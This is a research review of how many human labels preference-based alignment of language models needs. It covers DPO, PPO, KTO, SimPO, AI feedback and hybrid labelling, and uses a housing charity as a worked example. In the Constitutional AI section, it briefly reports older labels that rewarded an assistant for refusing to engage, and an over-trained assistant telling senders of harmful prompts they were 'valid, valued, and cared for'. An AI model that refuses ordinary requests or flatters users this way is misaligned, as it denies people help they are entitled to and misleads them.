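Much of the data was synthetic. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics demonstrations and scored the responses for the preference pairs, and the instruction-following data was also machine-made. The helpfulness demonstrations were the existing responses with the highest human ratings, and the summarisation demonstrations were summaries from Reddit. Nobody hired annotators to write demonstrations for this experiment, so we can learn little from it about what happens when annotators are tired or write worse answers than the model could.

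### The price ratio

The fourfold saving comes from counting examples, as if a demonstration and a preference label cost the same. The table shows the saving at other prices, with the cost of one preference label as the unit. The smaller dataset contains 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference labels, and the larger contains 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference labels.

| Price of a demonstration | Cost of the smaller dataset | Cost of the larger dataset | Saving |
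|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 labels | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2 times |
| 1 label | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4 times |
| 2 labels | 6,250 | 35,000 | 5.6 times |
| 5 labels | 10,000 | 80,000 | 8 times |
| 10 labels | 16,250 | 155,000 | 9.5 times |

The two datasets gave about the same performance, so using the one with a quarter as many examples could cut the cost by a factor of two to nearly ten.

For their synthetic mathematics data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human data, they cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and Lee and colleagues' figure of $0.67 per preference. They describe this as a ratio between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, but the figures give a ratio between 0.75 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Either range seems low for difficult work, because at $20 an hour a dollar buys three minutes, which isn't enough to write a careful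 answer about a tenant's deposit.

They also redrew their mathematics and instruction-following curves for price ratios from 10 to 1 down to 1 to 5. After some initial demonstrations, spending the rest of the budget on preferences was usually better. The exceptions were small budgets and cases where a demonstration cost much less than a preference label, which could happen if an organisation already has good answers on file, such as a charity's past letters to tenants.

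### Information per unit of cost

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, derive a rule for dividing a budget between two kinds of feedback. They consider a researcher who wants to estimate some quantity and already has two AI models' guesses for every case. For each case, the researcher can buy the true answer or, more cheaply, a person's judgement of which guess is closer to it. If the true answer costs ρ times as much as a judgement, the best plan includes some judgements whenever

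ρ > (e1 − e3)/(e2 − e3)

Here e1 is how much of the relevant variation between cases the true answer explains, e2 is how much the guesses and a judgement explain together, and e3 is how much the guesses explain alone. The top of the fraction is what a true answer adds to the guesses, and the bottom is what a judgement adds. So judgements are worth buying when they give more information per dollar than true answers do.

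Suppose the housing charity wants to know the average amount that landlords wrongly deduct from deposits. A lawyer charges $60 to work out the correct figure for one case, or $10 to judge which of two AI estimates looks closer. In a pilot, a correct figure adds 8 units of information and a judgement adds 2. The price ratio of 6 is higher than the information ratio of 4, so the charity should buy some judgements, which give 0.2 units per dollar compared with 0.13 for correct figures. If the lawyer charged only $30 for a correct figure, it would give 0.27 units per dollar, and the rule would no longer guarantee that the charity should buy any judgements.

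The charity needs to buy some true answers, however cheap judgements are. If the two estimates are $100 and $200, a lawyer can correctly say that $200 is closer whether the true figure is $210 or $2,000. Dong and colleagues prove that, when true answers contain information that judgements lack, the estimation error grows without limit as the share of true answers approaches zero.

In simulations and on a dataset of 5,512 online requests rated for politeness, their method gave more precise estimates than spending the whole budget on true answers. In both tests, they calculated the judgements from the true answers instead of collecting them from people, and they didn't train a language model. How much a model learns from another example depends heavily on what it has already learned. Raghavendra and colleagues' results suggest that the first few hundred demonstrations may be worth far more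 per dollar than any preference label, and the next few thousand far less. A developer who applies the rule should compare the value of the next $1,000 spent on each form of feedback, and repeat the comparison as the dataset grows.

### Thumbs up or down

Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) in 2024 to train models on unpaired votes. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) explains that KTO was attractive because people using a product can supply these votes, which often makes them easier to collect than comparisons. KTO assumes that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and its results depend on how well that assumption describes their preferences.

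A vote doesn't compare one response with another, so the algorithm has to supply a baseline. KTO uses an average over other responses in the same training batch. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a successor, BCO, that changes this average to make training more stable.

When annotators are paid, collecting votes instead of pairs saves less than it seems to. By the charity's timings, a vote takes 1.5 minutes and a pair takes 2, so annotators can produce 8,000 votes or 6,000 pairs in 200 hours. A researcher could also split those 6,000 pairs into 12,000 votes, doubling the number of examples without collecting more feedback.

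*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gets a promising result from votes by adapting KTO to LLaDA, a model that fills in a passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On two sets of test prompts, the new model won 65.9% and 62.3% of comparisons with the original LLaDA. LLaDA-1.5, trained on about 350,000 preference pairs, won 57.2% and 60.3%. The researchers warn that the two models' training data differed in source as well as amount, so the result doesn't show that training on votes takes fewer labels than training on pairs.

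Raghavendra and colleagues also repeated part of their experiment with KTO and found results similar to those with DPO, including the need for some demonstrations before preference training in mathematics. None of these studies had the same annotators spend equal time on votes and on pairs. Until one does, the best argument for votes is that a company may already have millions of them.

### Several forms on one task

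*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. The forms were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between such groups. Each reward model learned from 10,000 examples of one form.

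The two forms of feedback based on descriptions generally gave the best policies, although demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. Other forms matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many environments. When Metz and colleagues added errors, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons got worse faster than those trained on descriptions.

This is good evidence that comparisons aren't always the most informative form, but it doesn't show which form is cheapest. A person would take far longer to give 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 ratings. The descriptions also came from a program that averaged the true reward over similar moments, which people can't do. The researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

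Giving each form of feedback a different number of examples is fair only if the numbers reflect what each form costs to collect. *MAVRL* (2026) compares demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and signals to stop. It allows one demonstration and 64 comparisons in simple grid worlds, but 32 demonstrations and 256 comparisons in a lunar-landing game. If a demonstration takes as long as 20 comparisons, the 64 comparisons in the grid worlds take about three times as long as the one demonstration, while the 32 demonstrations in the landing game take two and a half times as long as the 256 comparisons.

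Collecting every form of feedback doesn't reliably remove the need to choose among them. When Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models, the combination matched the best single form on a running task but did no better than the average single form on a walking task. Their early tests suggested that a few well-chosen forms work better together than all six.

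## Does the training algorithm change how many labels are needed?

Many published algorithms for training on preference pairs are variations on DPO. When researchers tune these properly and train them on the same pairs, the best usually score within a few points of each other. Methods that use the labels in very different ways can differ much more. In AlpacaFarm, PPO had a win rate of 55% and simple finetuning on the preferred responses had 38%, though both used the same 10,000 human comparisons.

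The main comparisons of algorithms each test only one quantity of preference labels. They show which algorithm did best with those labels, but not how many more labels another algorithm would have needed to match it.

### One pair, five algorithms

Take the tenant's question again, where the annotator preferred answer A, about fair wear and tear, to answer B, about seeing a lawyer.

With PPO, the pair affects training only through the reward model. DPO trains directly on the pair, widening the gap between A and B relative to the starting model. This effect weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

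Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives that gap a target:

loss = ( log[p(A)/p0(A)] − log[p(B)/p0(B)] − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, the target is 5. Training raises the probability of A relative to B until the ratio is about 148 times its starting value. If the ratio goes higher, training lowers it again, which limits how far a single label can move the policy.

KTO treats a preference pair as two separate labels, so it doesn't use the comparison between two answers to the same prompt.

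Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the starting model from the loss. Their algorithm uses a(A), the average log-probability of the tokens in answer A, where a token is a word or part of a word:

loss = −log σ( β·[a(A) − a(B)] − γ )

Averaging keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they contain more tokens, and γ is the margin by which A should lead. Meng and colleagues made these changes because DPO measures only how far probabilities have moved from the starting model. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs.

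### PPO against DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO and, separately, with DPO on human comparisons Anthropic released in 2022. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives PPO a 56% win rate. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses, where PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

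They attribute PPO's advantage to how it treats answers that the preference labels don't cover. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the only label prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, even if the model gives the third answer 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty applies to whatever the model writes during training, so it discourages answers that the starting model would never have given. DPO's loss also compares the model with the starting model, but only on the responses in the labelled pairs.

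The choice of data made a much bigger difference than the gap between 56% and 44%. On a dataset about safety, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Training the model first to imitate safe responses from the same dataset raised this to 71.8%. Also removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. DPO therefore became much safer with fewer labels, although the last step made its answers considerably less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% without any of these changes.

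PPO's performance also depends heavily on how well developers implement it. On introductory programming problems, a basic version lowered the share that a 34-billion-parameter model solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches and two other changes, PPO raised the share to 44.4%. PPO beat DPO by wide margins on programming, but we can learn little about human labels from these results, because PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases.

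A year later, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, got the opposite result. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. A larger Gemma model judged the results against the SFT model:

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless chat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
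| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) generates several responses to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

DPO led PPO by about 10 points, but the two methods used different labels. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, which gave it the advantage of labels on current outputs. They tuned PPO's learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature, but not its batch size, which had a large effect in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The win rates come from only 200 prompts and a judge that was about 70% accurate. Some training runs also collapsed, and one model answered a request for a summary by repeating "increa".

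Spangher and colleagues report that earlier work on the Allen Institute's Tülu models found PPO slightly ahead of DPO on several tests, and that the choice of datasets also mattered. Overall, the evidence modestly favours PPO over DPO on a fixed set of pairs, provided the team can implement PPO well. PPO's advantage may come partly from its ability to use unlabelled prompts.

### Eight losses with equal tuning

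For algorithms that train directly on pairs, the strongest comparison is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, because the researchers tuned every method over the same range of settings. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 labelled. Four of their eight losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the gap between the two responses. The other four are pointwise and push each response up or down separately. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

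| Loss | Type | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% |

Before preference training, the model had a win rate of 2.6%, so every loss achieved most of the available improvement. The pairwise losses average 20.1% and the pointwise ones 15.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest gap, which would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. Mistral 7B, from a different model family, showed the same pattern.

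Within the pairwise group, SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Meng and colleagues reported leads of up to 7.5 points on the same test. Random variation could account for some of the difference, since *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that changing the seed can move chat win rates by 3 to 4 points.

The researchers suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity that could go towards harder pairs, because they keep raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one even when the model already orders the pair correctly. This waste should matter most on tasks of medium difficulty. On an easier summarisation task, models trained with each of the eight losses won between 87% and 93% of comparisons, and the type of loss made no clear difference.

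Tuning had a larger effect than the choice of loss. Adding a β parameter to ASFT, which originally had none, raised its win rate on the summarisation task by 43.4 points. After tuning, the best and worst of the eight algorithms were 5.4 points apart.

The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations that the model imitated before preference training, from 2,079 to 207,865. With all eight losses, about a tenth of the demonstrations was enough to reach at least 95% of the full-data score. With 3% of the demonstrations, ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO, although it came last in the table above. The best loss can therefore depend on the amount of data, but the number of preference pairs stayed the same, so these results don't show how scores change with the number of preference labels.

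### Does the ranking change with model size?

Li addressed this in 2026 with about 240 training runs in the OXRL software framework, using Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Much of that change comes from how Li scored the answers, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears against choosing an algorithm by testing it on a small model.

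The main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Li's main results use strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it is in the expected format. Flexible scoring accepts the answer in more places.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
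| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO ranks fourth of five methods at 7 billion parameters, and the gap between the best and worst methods halves from 9.4 points to 4.7. SimPO's score drops, which is odd because the flexible rule is more forgiving. Li attributes the drop to unusually good formatting, but the rule may also have picked up a wrong number from text after the answer. SFT falls from first to last under both rules, which is still some evidence that rankings change with model size.

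Formatting also affected the results at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. After training with SFT, DPO or SimPO, the flexible score fell to between 41% and 44%. SFT and DPO count as improvements in the main results because their strict scores rose, even though the models had become much worse at producing the right number.

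The 7-billion-parameter results also come from effectively one run per method, because a bug made the component that shuffles the training data use the same seed whatever Li had specified. Li fixed the bug and repeated the runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion. In the repeats, SimPO's score at 1.5 billion fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion is only about 1.4 standard errors on 1,319 test problems, before allowing for any variation between runs.

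Li trained the largest models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and most of the smaller ones by updating all their weights. To check whether this explained the change in ranking, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found differences of at most 1.6 points. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation, though nobody trained the 7-billion-parameter model without LoRA to confirm this.

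### SimPO's settings

Li set β to 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, and set SimPO's γ to 0.5. Li describes the settings for the DPO variants as each method's published defaults, but this is wrong for SimPO. Meng and colleagues used a β of 2.0 or 2.5, and batches of 128 pairs where Li used 8.

The effect follows from SimPO's formula, in which a pair meets the margin when the gap in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers exceeds γ/β. With Li's settings, that gap is 5, so a typical token in the preferred answer has to be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. Meng and colleagues used γ/β values from 0.12 to 0.8, so the token has to be between 1.1 and 2.2 times as probable.

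A small β also makes SimPO push almost equally hard on every pair. The strength of the push is proportional to σ(γ − β × gap). With Li's settings, this factor falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 as the gap rises from 0 to 1. With the settings Meng and colleagues used for one of their Llama models, it falls from 0.80 to 0.25, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong.

Other researchers also recommend values of β at least ten times Li's. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) suggests 1.0 to 1.5, and *RePO* (2025) reports that SimPO kept improving as β rose from 1 to 10. They disagree on the best value, perhaps because SimPO is highly sensitive to β and the right choice depends on the data, as *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues.

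SimPO ranked first under strict scoring at 7 billion parameters with the same β, so poor settings can't fully explain why it ranked last at 1.5 billion. Better settings might still have kept it out of last place at the smaller size.

### Twenty variants and two maths tests

SimPO's settings also affect Li's other main result, that none of 19 variants significantly beat plain DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

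Eleven of the 19 variants had a higher average than DPO. Li puts the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, but the data are compatible with larger gains. The 95% interval for ORPO's lead over DPO is about 1.3 to 6.9 points, without correcting for the number of variants tested.

The spread between runs, which the significance tests depend on, is also hard to interpret. Li reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions, counting DPO, had exactly the same final training loss on all five seeds, apparently because of the shuffling bug. Identical runs should get identical scores, but the results show a spread of at least 0.6 points for all 20.

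The choice of algorithm mattered much less outside the task that Li trained on. Five methods, including SFT and an online one, were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of harder problems. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the methods can't be ranked by these scores. All the training used GSM8K problems, and it barely affected other abilities. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% before training. Algorithms will look equally good on any task where training barely changes performance. Testing whether the choice of algorithm matters for MATH would require training on problems like those in MATH.

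The online method, a version of GRPO, had the best GSM8K score at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO. It probably learned from a different signal than DPO did. Li doesn't state which reward it used, but the description of the oxRL software, *An Claude-friendly framework for any post-training*, lists automatic checks of mathematical correctness. If Li used those checks, the online method got feedback on whether each new answer was right, while DPO had only a fixed set of pairs.

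None of these runs used human judgments of responses. Li made the preference pairs from the models' own answers to maths problems, and SFT learned from reference solutions instead of the pairs. People disagree far more about which chat response is better than about the answer to a maths problem, so these runs were a poor test of how well an algorithm handles contradictory labels.

### From scores to label counts

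Even if ORPO's lead over DPO is real, we can't tell how many labels it would save, because Li didn't measure how steep DPO's learning curve is. Li's runs were also short. Their settings suggest that each used between 400 and 1,200 pairs, depending on whether the three passes repeated the same ones, while UltraFeedback has about 60,000. An algorithm that learns quickly from its first thousand pairs could do well in Li's study but have no advantage after training on all of UltraFeedback, because the others could catch up by then. So if two algorithms get the same score after 60,000 pairs, one may still have reached that score with far fewer.

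Two of the experiments on saving labels varied both the algorithm and the amount of feedback, though neither was designed to measure how many labels one algorithm saves over another. Raghavendra and colleagues saw little difference between KTO and DPO. Melikidze and colleagues found that, when the dataset was large, actively selecting pairs helped less with IPO and SimPO than with DPO. Active selection may therefore save a different number of labels with other algorithms than it does with DPO.

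Trying a second offline algorithm is cheap because it can reuse the same labels. By Li's figures, training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO takes about six hours on one processor, or $18 at $3 an hour, which is the price of 27 human labels at Lee and colleagues' estimate. Finding out which of the two resulting models people prefer can cost far more, because telling a 52% win rate from a tie takes about 4,900 direct comparisons, or roughly $3,300 at the same price per label. Unless a quick test shows a large difference, a small team would probably do better to keep plain DPO and spend that money on more training labels.

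## How much human labelling can AI feedback replace?

AI feedback means training on a model's labels in place of people's. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label from a language model costs $0.06, so the $3,300 that buys 4,900 human judgements would buy about 55,000 from a model. For summarising and ordinary chat, AI feedback has worked about as well as human feedback. Hybrid methods, in which people label only a small share of the data, look promising, but the strongest claim about how small that share can be comes from a test that collected no new human labels. Most of these methods also rely on a model that had already learned from a lot of human feedback.

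### Three ways to share the work

Suppose the housing charity has 20,000 pairs of answers to label. It could write principles for a good answer, such as giving the right deadline and never promising a result, and have a model label every pair by them. It could have a model label every pair and then ask people to relabel the ones the model probably got wrong. Or people could label 1,000 pairs, and a model could label the other 19,000 using those as examples. Real systems often combine these methods.

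### Labels from written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used 16 written principles to train an Anthropic assistant to be harmless. They say they wrote the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Under one principle, the better response is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

A model that was already helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It criticised each answer using a randomly chosen principle and then rewrote it, and a new model learned to imitate the rewrites. The new model then wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate model picked the better one using another randomly chosen principle. The reward model learned from the resulting 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the preference data.

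Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The annotators who supplied those older labels had judged only harm, so their labels often rewarded refusing to engage. In the new test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer responses in which the assistant explained its objections, a standard the older labels did not reflect.

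With written principles, developers who change their minds about what they want can edit a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. A label count for a single project doesn't include that saving.

### AI and human labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues made the more direct comparison. They took existing human-labelled pairs for three tasks, had Google's PaLM 2 label them again, and trained one policy on each set of labels. People then judged the policies' responses. The table shows win rates against the SFT model for the first two tasks and the share of responses rated harmless for the third, which was 64% for the SFT model.

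| Task | AI labels | Human labels | AI labels, adjusted for length | Human labels, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful chat | 63% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless chat | 88% | 76% | 91% | 78% |

When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful chat. The researchers collected ratings for only about 2,000 prompts across all their experiments, so they could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

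The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On helpful chat, they were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for those trained on human labels. The policies trained with the two kinds of reward model were still equally good, so a team that checked only reward-model accuracy would have wrongly rejected the AI labels. For summaries, training a reward model on both sets of labels didn't help. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, which is not a significant difference.

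Other early evidence was less favourable. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a 2023 benchmark by Mohta and colleagues in which models trained on AI labels consistently did worse than models trained on human ones.

AI feedback should also be compared with having the AI judge write the training answers itself. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many developers first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4 to label preferences. When the researchers had GPT-4 write the answers instead, imitation alone matched or beat the two-step method for every starting model they tried. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from GPT-4 compensating for the weaker answers from GPT-3.5.

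### Sending the hard pairs to people

If AI labels are right on easy pairs, human effort should go to the rest. Miranda and colleagues built HyPER, which divides pairs between human and AI labellers. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. Miranda and colleagues tested it on reward models and best-of-n sampling, but not on policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning.

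In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained policies and report matching full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair. A reward model learns from those labels and then scores the same pairs. Where it strongly agrees with GPT-4o, the label is probably right. Where it strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label without human review. People label pairs from the next range, where the reward model disagrees less strongly or has no clear preference. A new reward model then learns from the AI labels that look reliable and from the human labels, which are each repeated four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh them. This cycle runs several times.

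Xu and colleagues used the final labels to train policies with DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the policies' responses with the SFT model's:

| Labels used for training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
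| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The "correction" in the fourth row undermines the 6–7% figure. The human labels came from two existing public datasets, with 161,000 and 93,000 pairs. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of these labels and reversed every label that didn't match the model's choice, which was 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels. Each "human" label that RLTHF requested was therefore the choice of a model trained on 100% of the human labels.

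Such an annotator is much more consistent than a person, so another model can learn its preferences from fewer examples. RLTHF's reward models agreed with the corrected labels 88–90% of the time, while Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained on human labels for the same kinds of data, predicted people's choices 72–79% of the time.

As a rough estimate, if the reversed labels were random mistakes, real annotators would give about half the signal on chat and 60% on summaries. The method would then need about 4 times as many labels on chat (24% of the full dataset) and 2.8 times as many on summaries (19%). That is still far fewer than the full dataset, but nobody has run the experiment with people.

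There is stronger evidence that some new human information is needed. When Xu and colleagues ran the method for five rounds on chat without human labels, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, it reached 87.7%, but only 75.8% when they neither repeated the human labels nor filtered out doubtful AI ones. A few thousand good labels can have almost no effect if far more AI labels outweigh them.

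A model can also choose which data people label, without labelling any itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, used AI scores to find the third of a dataset whose responses were all good and close in quality. On data labelled by GPT-4, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SimPO on that third gave a win rate of 25.2%, against 17.5% for the full dataset. On human-labelled data, the win rate was 4.8% for the selected third, 4.2% for a random third and 4.7% for the full dataset. The model scored 4.0% before training, so training on the human-labelled set improved it very little and was a weak test of any selection rule.

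### Extending a small set of human labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest published example of using a model to extend human judgements. In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues tested their reward model on human-labelled pairs and looked for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. Language models labelled those pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues then trained the reward model on the AI labels.

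Liu and colleagues tested the first round with parts of the process removed. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human filtering raised it 2.3 points above the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, so more data did not make up for the lack of human guidance.

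The paper says only that people checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. It also says that the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, which comes to between 80,000 and 120,000. People therefore probably checked about 0.4% as many pairs as the 26 million in the final dataset. Nobody knows how many purely human labels would have produced an equally good reward model, and it could be far fewer than 26 million, so these figures don't show that AI replaced 99.6% of the human work.

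### Training without labels

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, May 2026) removes preference labels altogether. The policy writes a response, and a second model, the verifier, calculates the probability that it would have written each token. The token's reward is the natural logarithm of that probability. A token with a 50% probability scores −0.69 and one with a 5% probability scores −3.0, so the policy learns to write text to which the verifier assigns high probability.

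Two AI judges compared trained policies of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters with their own starting models on 805 prompts. The trained policies won in every case, with win rates of 52.5% to 71.4% in the main comparisons. For one policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best verifier gave a win rate of 70.0%, but a verifier with random weights still gave 55.8%, so part of the gain did not come from the verifier's knowledge.

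Gorbett and Shirazi also say that their method matches DPO, but it won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with a DPO-trained version of the same model. With 805 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a result that far below 50%. The two were closer against a common opponent, where their method won 36.2% of comparisons and DPO won 37.6%, up from 31.0% before training. The method therefore seems to achieve much of DPO's improvement without preference labels, at least in very small models.

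Only the new training was "label-free". The verifier was Gemma, a Google model that had already learned to follow instructions. Rewarding a policy for sounding like Gemma passes on to the policy whatever Gemma learned from people, including its mistakes.

### New labels and old labels

The marginal number of human labels is the number of new labels a project has to collect. The total also includes the labels used to train the judge and any other models the method relies on. Some methods need very few new labels but have a very high total.

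Suppose the charity can reach the same win rate in three ways. It can have people label everything. It can use a hybrid method with a modest judge trained on 50,000 human labels. Or it can have a powerful judge, trained on a million human labels, apply written principles while people check 200 of its decisions. All the numbers are invented.

| Method | New labels | Labels behind the judge | Total | Total if 100 projects share the judge |
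|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Hybrid | 2,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 | 2,500 |
| Principles | 200 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,200 | 10,200 |

The principles method uses the fewest human labels if only new labels count, the people-only method uses the fewest if all labels count, and the hybrid uses the fewest if the old labels are divided among 100 projects. If both judges serve the same number of projects, that number must be at least 51 for the principles method to use fewer labels per project than the people-only method, and at least 528 for it to use fewer than the hybrid.

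For a charity that can rent a judge, the marginal number of labels is the right one, because the labels used to train the judge already exist whether or not the charity uses it. The total matters to anyone asking whether AI could be aligned with very little human feedback. It also matters to a team working in a language or profession that the judge's training hardly covered, since those labels may not help there and the team may have to collect its own.

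Developers usually don't disclose enough to calculate the total human labelling behind AI feedback, but it isn't always large. Lee and colleagues used a judge that had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. In most of Bai and colleagues' runs, the judge was a pretrained model with no preference training. Both projects still used human labels elsewhere. For example, Lee and colleagues chose the wording of their prompts by checking the judge against 3,000 to 4,000 human choices per task.

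### Where AI labels fall short

If an AI judge's mistakes were random, its low price would easily make up for them. Liu and colleagues had different annotators relabel their human-checked pairs and measured how often they agreed with the original labels:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
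| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

An annotator who agrees 63% of the time gives 26% of the full signal (63% minus 37%), while one who agrees 76% of the time gives 52%. A human label would therefore be worth about four AI labels on subjective questions and about one and a half on objective ones. At Lee and colleagues' prices, a human label costs the same as 11 AI labels, so AI labels would be better value for both kinds of question.

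The case against AI labels depends on errors that don't average out as more labels are collected. Some of these errors are easy to fix. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two responses, the smallest PaLM 2 model chose the one in the same position 56% of the time, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. This doesn't help when the judge can't do the task. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with known correct answers, GPT-4o got 50.6% of the knowledge questions right, which is about chance. Even a large number of such labels would teach a policy little about which answer is true. Better judges reduce the problem. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 tests, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 67.5% on the same questions at its highest setting, and 100% on programming.

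A judge can also make the same errors as the model it is training. If both give a tenant 30 days to dispute a deduction when the law allows 14, the judge will reward the wrong deadline every time. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained too long on AI feedback and the assistant began telling people who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Gorbett and Shirazi got better results with a verifier from a different model family (70.0%) than with a copy of the policy's own starting model (63.0%), though the outside verifier was also much larger.

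Self-training can help even when the judge and the policy share blind spots. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was exactly the same model as the starting policy, and people still preferred the trained policy's helpful responses 66% of the time. A model can often recognise a better answer than the one it would usually write, though it can't correct mistakes it doesn't recognise.

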